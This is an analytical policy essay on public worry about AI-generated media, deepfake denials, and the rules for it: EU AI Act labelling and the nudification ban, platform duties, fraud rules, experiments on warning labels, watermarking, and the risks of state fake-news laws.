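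Some caution was reasonable. On 4 March, Shayan Sardarizadeh of the BBC's verification team said the war might already have set a record for viral AI-made videos and images in a conflict, according to the EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. Citizen Lab had also found that an Israeli-backed campaign used AI-made videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. But the doubters were wrong to remain just as suspicious after better copies and outside witnesses had appeared.

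Their main clue, extra fingers, was also out of date. Courses on spotting AI images teach people to look for this error, but newer generators have largely stopped making it. A tip that once helped people recognise fakes had become a reason to reject a real video. This is close to what Chesney and Citron feared from public education, except that it didn't take a liar to make people doubt the video. The rumour harmed Netanyahu, who was telling the truth about being alive, and benefited whoever wanted it to spread.

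Something similar happened in Sudan on a larger scale. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that its main enemy, the paramilitary leader known as Hemedti, was dead and that AI had produced every later appearance. Some said the man in the videos was a twin or a humanoid robot. Automatic detectors found no deepfake. Mohamed reports that the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later questioned 378 people who had seen one of the videos, and that 47.4% either disbelieved it or were unsure.

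Sudanese commenters had overwhelmingly rejected AI as an excuse for Ardol, yet nearly half of these respondents were at least open to the idea that videos of Hemedti were fake. Sudan's general level of worry about AI cannot explain both reactions. Many people hated Hemedti or hoped that his death would end the war, and a third of the 557 people in another part of the survey said that news of his death had made them happy. In the model, a country has no single r, because each listener expects more fakes among recordings they would prefer not to believe. A national average of worry would therefore poorly predict whose denials succeed.

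## Rules for AI-generated media

Polls showing public worry about synthetic media justify state restrictions only if the worry is a sign of real harm and the restrictions would reduce that harm without doing more damage than they prevent.

### Worry as evidence and worry as a demand

Public worry is a poor guide to where the harm is. A regulator who set priorities by polls would put Spain ahead of France, even though misinformation makes up a larger share of French feeds, and would overlook Singapore's heavy fraud losses.

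Public worry can still count as a demand for rules without proof of harm. A town, for example, can ban billboards simply because residents dislike them. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, defended AI labels on similar grounds in the Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), saying that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see. If they have that right, labels are worth having even if they don't change anyone's beliefs.

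No single rule had majority support in the June 2026 Eurobarometer, where 44% favoured stricter penalties, 40% rules for platforms and 38% labels on AI content. Support for stricter penalties also leaves open how a court should tell a lie from an honest mistake. People seem more united about children. The European Commission's *Flash Eurobarometer* (2026) reports that 70% of Europeans worry about online grooming and sexual exploitation, and that a large majority want the EU to do more to protect children online.

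Laws on synthetic media have to respect free speech even when a clear majority supports them. According to *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (Mills, 2026), federal courts in the United States had struck down deepfake laws in Montana, California and Hawaii by September 2026 for violating the constitutional right to free speech. One person who challenged the California rules had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris.

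The three readings of worry call for different rules, and each kind of rule can make another problem worse.

| If the worry reflects | Rules that fit | How they can backfire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fakes that injure particular people | Criminal law, removal on request, fraud controls | Fast removal can take down genuine footage |
| Misleading posts in feeds | Duties on platforms, AI labels | Wrong labels can discredit real videos |
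| Distrust and false denials | Ways to prove that a recording is authentic | Genuine leaks without such proof become easier to deny |

### Protecting people whom fakes injure

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that MrDeepFakes, the largest site for AI-made pornography, shut down in May 2025 after Congress passed the act. The immediate cause was the loss of an important service provider, so the law's role is unclear.

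A short deadline suits this harm because the victim suffers whether or not viewers believe the image. But it leaves platforms little time to check a request, and the act protects them if they remove too much in good faith. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. The risk of wrongful removal is tolerable for sexual images, which few people have a good reason to publish without consent, but it would be much greater if the same deadline applied to political clips.

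The EU has concentrated on the tools. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited "nudification" systems, which make sexual images of real people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). An amendment passed in July added the ban (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). It covers AI systems intended for this purpose, as well as general systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

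The second part fits Grok, but the ban would probably have missed many of the images that Grok made in January, because many users asked for bikinis. The ban applies only when an image reveals intimate parts or shows sexual activity, and the European Union's text expressly excludes partly nude pictures that do neither. The narrow scope is deliberate, since the regulation's justification for interfering with free expression rests partly on the ban covering only realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented.

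Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). An app maker with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €70,000, which may not deter someone who can reopen under another name.

The AI Act also does little about the person who uses the app, because it exempts purely personal, non-professional use. A man who makes a fake of his former girlfriend at home may fall outside it, which leaves his case to criminal law. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes without consent. Sending the fake to one person, such as the victim's husband, might not count as publishing. South Korea went further in 2024 and made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes,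 with up to three years in prison.

Fraud rules can work even when no one knows whether AI was involved. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. This gives both banks a reason to stop suspicious transfers, whether or not the caller used a cloned voice. A 2025 law in Singapore lets the police order banks to block transfers by victims who refuse to believe they are being scammed. Because criminals will not label their calls as AI-generated, these rules suit voice-cloning scams better than AI labels do.

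### What the EU's labelling rules require

Article 50 of the AI Act requires transparency but does not restrict the use of AI, as the law firm Paul Weiss points out. Its main duties fall on providers and deployers. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, must put a machine-readable mark in the images, audio, video and text their systems generate. Deployers, the people and organisations that use AI professionally, must tell viewers when they publish a deepfake.

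The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes that, under the draft guidelines of May 2026, the duty to label deepfakes applies even if nobody meant to deceive. The rules are lighter for satire and art, where the disclosure must not spoil the work. Deployers must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

These duties began on 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Content in circulation before August needs no mark, according to the law firm Cobalt. Companies that fail to mark their output risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

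The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain whom the rules cover. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The table applies the guidelines to some familiar cases.

| Case | Does the AI company have to mark it? | Does the person who posts it have to label it? |
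| --- | --- | --- |
| A party's deepfake of an opponent | Yes | Yes |
| The same deepfake, made by a voter at home for fun | Yes | Probably not |
| An AI-made doctor who sells honey | Yes | Unclear, since no such doctor exists |
| The Haifa clip, posted from the Philippines | Yes, if the tool is on the EU market | Perhaps, if the page is professional and foresees viewers in the EU |
| A real photo with a false caption | No | No |

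Most misinformation, like the case in the last row, uses no AI images or video, so perfect compliance with Article 50 would leave most of it unchanged.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary. It helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act and adds no duties beyond those in the act. Signatories promise to make their marks hard to remove and to offer a tool that checks whether content carries one (Munch 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Signatories who publish deepfakes also promise labels that people will notice immediately under normal conditions.

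The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not xAI, Midjourney or TikTok. The law still binds these three, but they will have to show that they comply in some other way. Few authorities are ready to check. *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, was the first national enforcer in the EU, and that the common technical standards for marks are still unfinished.

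### Duties on platforms

Under the AI Act, a platform that only passes on other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer. The European Commission's guidelines strongly encourage platforms to preserve the marks that identify AI-generated content, but do not make them liable under the Act if they fail to. This is a large gap, because viewers won't see a mark that no platform reads or displays.

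The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks that their services pose to elections, public debate and health. The act suggests labelling deepfakes as one way to do this. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The act does not make false statements illegal, so a platform can meet its duties by changing what it recommends, without deleting posts.

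A separate code on disinformation became part of this system in July 2025. Signatories promise, among other things, to cut off advertising money for disinformation and work with fact-checkers. The code is voluntary, and X left an earlier version in 2023.

China has stricter rules. Since September 2025, AI services there have had to add both a visible label and a hidden mark to the content they generate. Platforms must check posts for the hidden mark and label those that carry it. If a platform finds no mark but its own checks point to AI, it must label the post as suspected AI content. Gao and colleagues, whose review predates the wave of rules in 2026, called China the only country that requires labels nationwide on every kind of AI content shared publicly.

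In most places the platforms have set their own rules. Gao and colleagues collected the policies of 40 popular platforms in spring 2025 and found that about two-thirds explicitly covered AI-generated content. Most of these extended existing rules to AI content or asked users to disclose it. The others relied on their general rules, which may be enough to address fraud or abuse but don't help viewers learn how an image was made.

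Automatic checks like the Chinese ones make mistakes, and a larger share of their labels is wrong when fakes are rare. The detector in the Canadian election study correctly flagged 77.9% of AI images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of real ones. If 1% of 10,000 images were AI-made, it would flag about 78 fakes and 79 real images, so about half the labels would be wrong. If 6% were, about one label in seven would be wrong.

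### What labels do to viewers

Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether a label removes a deepfake's influence. In the second of their three experiments, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional official, John Carter, admitting that he took a bribe. Some saw a video of an actor, and others saw a deepfake that used the same script. Before watching, participants received no warning, a general warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that the video was a deepfake. The specific warning was false for those who saw the video of the actor.

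The table shows the share of people who thought Carter was guilty and cited the video as a reason. The share was 10.4% in a control group for whom noise covered the confession.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

The specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence. In the other two experiments, 53% and 56% of warned viewers still relied on the fake. Results were similar among those who said they believed the warning. The groups in the table had only 34 to 40 people each, so the percentages are uncertain.

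Carter exists only in the story, so viewers may also have judged his guilt as they would a film villain's, which is not what the researchers meant to ask. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used a scenario that people are less likely to read this way. They gave 1,250 people in the UK a written account of a hit-and-run accident, then showed most of them a deepfaked witness who blamed a local politician. The scenario is also fictional, but the politician and the accident exist outside the video, so viewers can dismiss the witness without dismissing the story. A warning that the video was probably fake lowered ratings of the politician's guilt considerably, but those ratings remained higher than among people who saw no video.

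Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that later fact-checks failed to undo all the damage that deepfakes did to politicians.

The general warning had a worse side effect. It did not make viewers more likely to think the video was a deepfake, but it weakened the influence of the real one. On a guilt scale from −3 to +3, the average rating after the real video fell from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings, consistent with evidence that broad alarms lower belief in true reports. General warnings may not help much with detection either. PsyPost describes an experiment in which people watched one deepfake of Tom Cruise among genuine clips. Despite a warning, 78.4% failed to identify the fake, and people were more likely to pick a genuine clip.

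Wrong labels can do more damage than general ones. When a specific warning falsely called the real confession a deepfake, the share of participants who held Carter guilty because of the confession fell by 24 percentage points. A politician who persuaded a platform to label an authentic recording as AI-made would gain more than they could expect from a denial. The size of the effect is unclear, though, because the same error made a difference of only four points in the third experiment, in which British viewers saw a fictional vegan influencer admit to eating meat.

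*Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 Americans read policy messages labeled as written by AI or by a human expert. Most believed the labels, but the labels did not affect how persuasive the messages were. This is reasonable if the arguments were good. Labels matter more for video, because viewers treat the footage itself as evidence that something happened.

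#### Noticing labels and trusting what has none

Participants in these experiments had to read the warning before the video started, so the results can't show how many people would notice a small icon in a feed. Participants also did not rely on the warning much. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, 42% of the 52 warned viewers who concluded that the video was a deepfake mentioned the warning as a reason, while 62% pointed to something in the video itself.

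Researchers disagree about whether labels reduce engagement with AI-generated content. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know content is AI-generated. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a study in which labels reduced belief in the content but hardly changed whether people said they would engage with it.

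Labelling some fakes can also make the unlabelled ones look more credible. Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect in 2020, after finding that people rated false headlines without a warning as more accurate when other false headlines carried one. At present, a missing label is almost no reassurance. If AI-made misinformation is 6% of posts on public affairs and 16.5% of it is labelled, it makes up 5.1% of the unlabelled posts. If the labelling rate rose to 90%, that share would fall to about 0.6%. Viewers would be right to feel safer, but they would also be less alert to the remaining fakes, which would come mostly from people who had deliberately avoided the label.

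### Marks, watermarks and proof of authenticity

The machine-readable marks that Article 50 requires are mainly provenance metadata and watermarks. Provenance metadata is a signed record of which tool made or edited a file, attached to that file. Taking a screenshot loses this record, and some platforms delete it on upload. A watermark is a faint pattern in the content itself. It survives copying better, but heavy editing can destroy it, and people who run a downloadable model on their own computer can often turn watermarking off.

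Text can be watermarked through word choice. Uuk describes Anthropic's version for its Claude models, which slightly influences which words are chosen and adds nothing to the text. As a simplified example, suppose a secret key marks half of all words as favoured. In 200 words of human writing, about 100 would be favoured, give or take seven. A model that slightly favours them might use 120, which a human text would reach by chance about three times in a thousand. In 20 words, the model would use about 12 and a human about 10, a difference that could easily be chance. The model could favour the words more strongly in short texts, but the writing would suffer. The experts who drafted the EU code set the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and many social media posts are shorter than that.

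Each company uses its own watermark, so a fact-checker may have to try several detection tools. Even if none of them finds a mark, the content may still be AI-made.

These marks show that something is synthetic, but people who face a false denial need proof that a recording is real. Some cameras can provide it by signing each picture when they take it, so anyone can later check whether the file has changed. A signed original from an independent news agency might have helped in the dispute over Netanyahu's apparent sixth finger, because it would have shown that the extra finger appeared only in the low-quality copies. It wouldn't have convinced people who distrust the agency, and a signature can't show that a scene wasn't staged.

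Signatures could also help liars. A secret recording of a politician made on an old phone will have no signature, and the person who made it may not want one that identifies the phone. If voters come to expect signatures, a guilty politician can point out that the leaked recording has none. People would then trust press footage more and leaks less. Journalists can reduce the problem a little by registering a digital fingerprint of a leaked file on the day they receive it. This proves that nobody has altered the file since then, but not that it was genuine when they received it.

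### When the state decides what is false

Laws against "fake news" give officials more power than any of these rules do, and governments have used that power against critics. In May 2020, Bangladeshi authorities arrested the writer Mushtaq Ahmed under the Digital Security Act. He had criticised the government's response to Covid-19 on Facebook, and the charges included spreading rumours. Courts repeatedly refused him bail, and he died in prison in February 2021. Three years later, Bangladesh was among the countries in Pew's survey where people were most likely to call made-up news a very big problem, a finding that a government could have cited to defend the law used to imprison Ahmed.

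Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods lets a minister order someone to publish a correction beside a statement that the minister considers false, and the original usually stays visible. The first order, in November 2019, went to an opposition politician, Brad Bowyer. Singaporeans worry little about made-up news, which could mean that the law works, that people trust the government, or that they are careful about what they tell pollsters.

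Short removal deadlines are dangerous because they in effect let officials decide what comes down. In February 2026, India cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content after an official order from 36 hours to three, under rules that also require labels on synthetic media. Three hours may be necessary when a fake could start a riot, but a platform can hardly contest an order in that time.

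South Korea's election law bans campaigning with realistic deepfakes, labelled or not, for 90 days before an election. Offenders risk up to seven years in prison. Officials only need to establish that AI made the video and that it is campaign material, so they don't have to judge whether its message is true. The ban addresses fakes that appear too late to rebut, but it also covers openly labelled jokes. There is still no good evidence that deepfakes have changed an election result.

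Rules are safer when they depend on facts a court can establish without judging a political claim, such as whether a woman consented to an image, whether a customer meant to pay a criminal, or whether AI made a video. These rules don't cover some important falsehoods, like a real photograph with a false caption, so fact-checkers and platforms will have to deal with those.

### What regulators could measure

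Public worry shows regulators that people want action, but not whether a rule has worked. A successful rule could even increase worry, if labels make people notice AI content they used to overlook. Better measures exist, though most need data that platforms hold.

| Aim of the rule | What to measure | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer victims of sexual deepfakes | Repeated anonymous surveys with the same questions | Genuine or consensual images removed after false requests |
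| Less fraud | Losses, with a sample of cases checked for AI | Honest payments that banks block |
| Less deception in feeds | Share of views that go to AI-made misinformation, and the share of it with a label | Real posts that carry an AI label |
| Less false denial | Time it takes to verify a disputed recording | Genuine recordings that people reject because they lack a signature |
| Better judgement by the public | Discernment in tests that include true items | Lower belief in true reports |

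The surveys have to be large to detect a fall in victimization. In the ten-country survey, 2.2% of adults reported being victims of deepfake pornography. Researchers would need about 2,100 people in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting that this rate had halved, and almost 16,000 to have the same chance of detecting a fall of one-fifth. The national samples in that survey were smaller than both figures, so researchers could reliably detect only a fall of more than half in any one country.

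Prevalence is easier to measure if platforms cooperate, but most did not fully cooperate with the SIMODS researchers. The Commission has some power to make them cooperate. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The effect of labels is harder to measure in the EU because the rules took effect in all 27 countries at once, leaving no member country without them for comparison. Britain could serve as a rough comparison, although global companies may mark their output there too. A platform could produce much better evidence by showing labels to a random half of its users for a few months, then testing what both halves believe, including about real videos.
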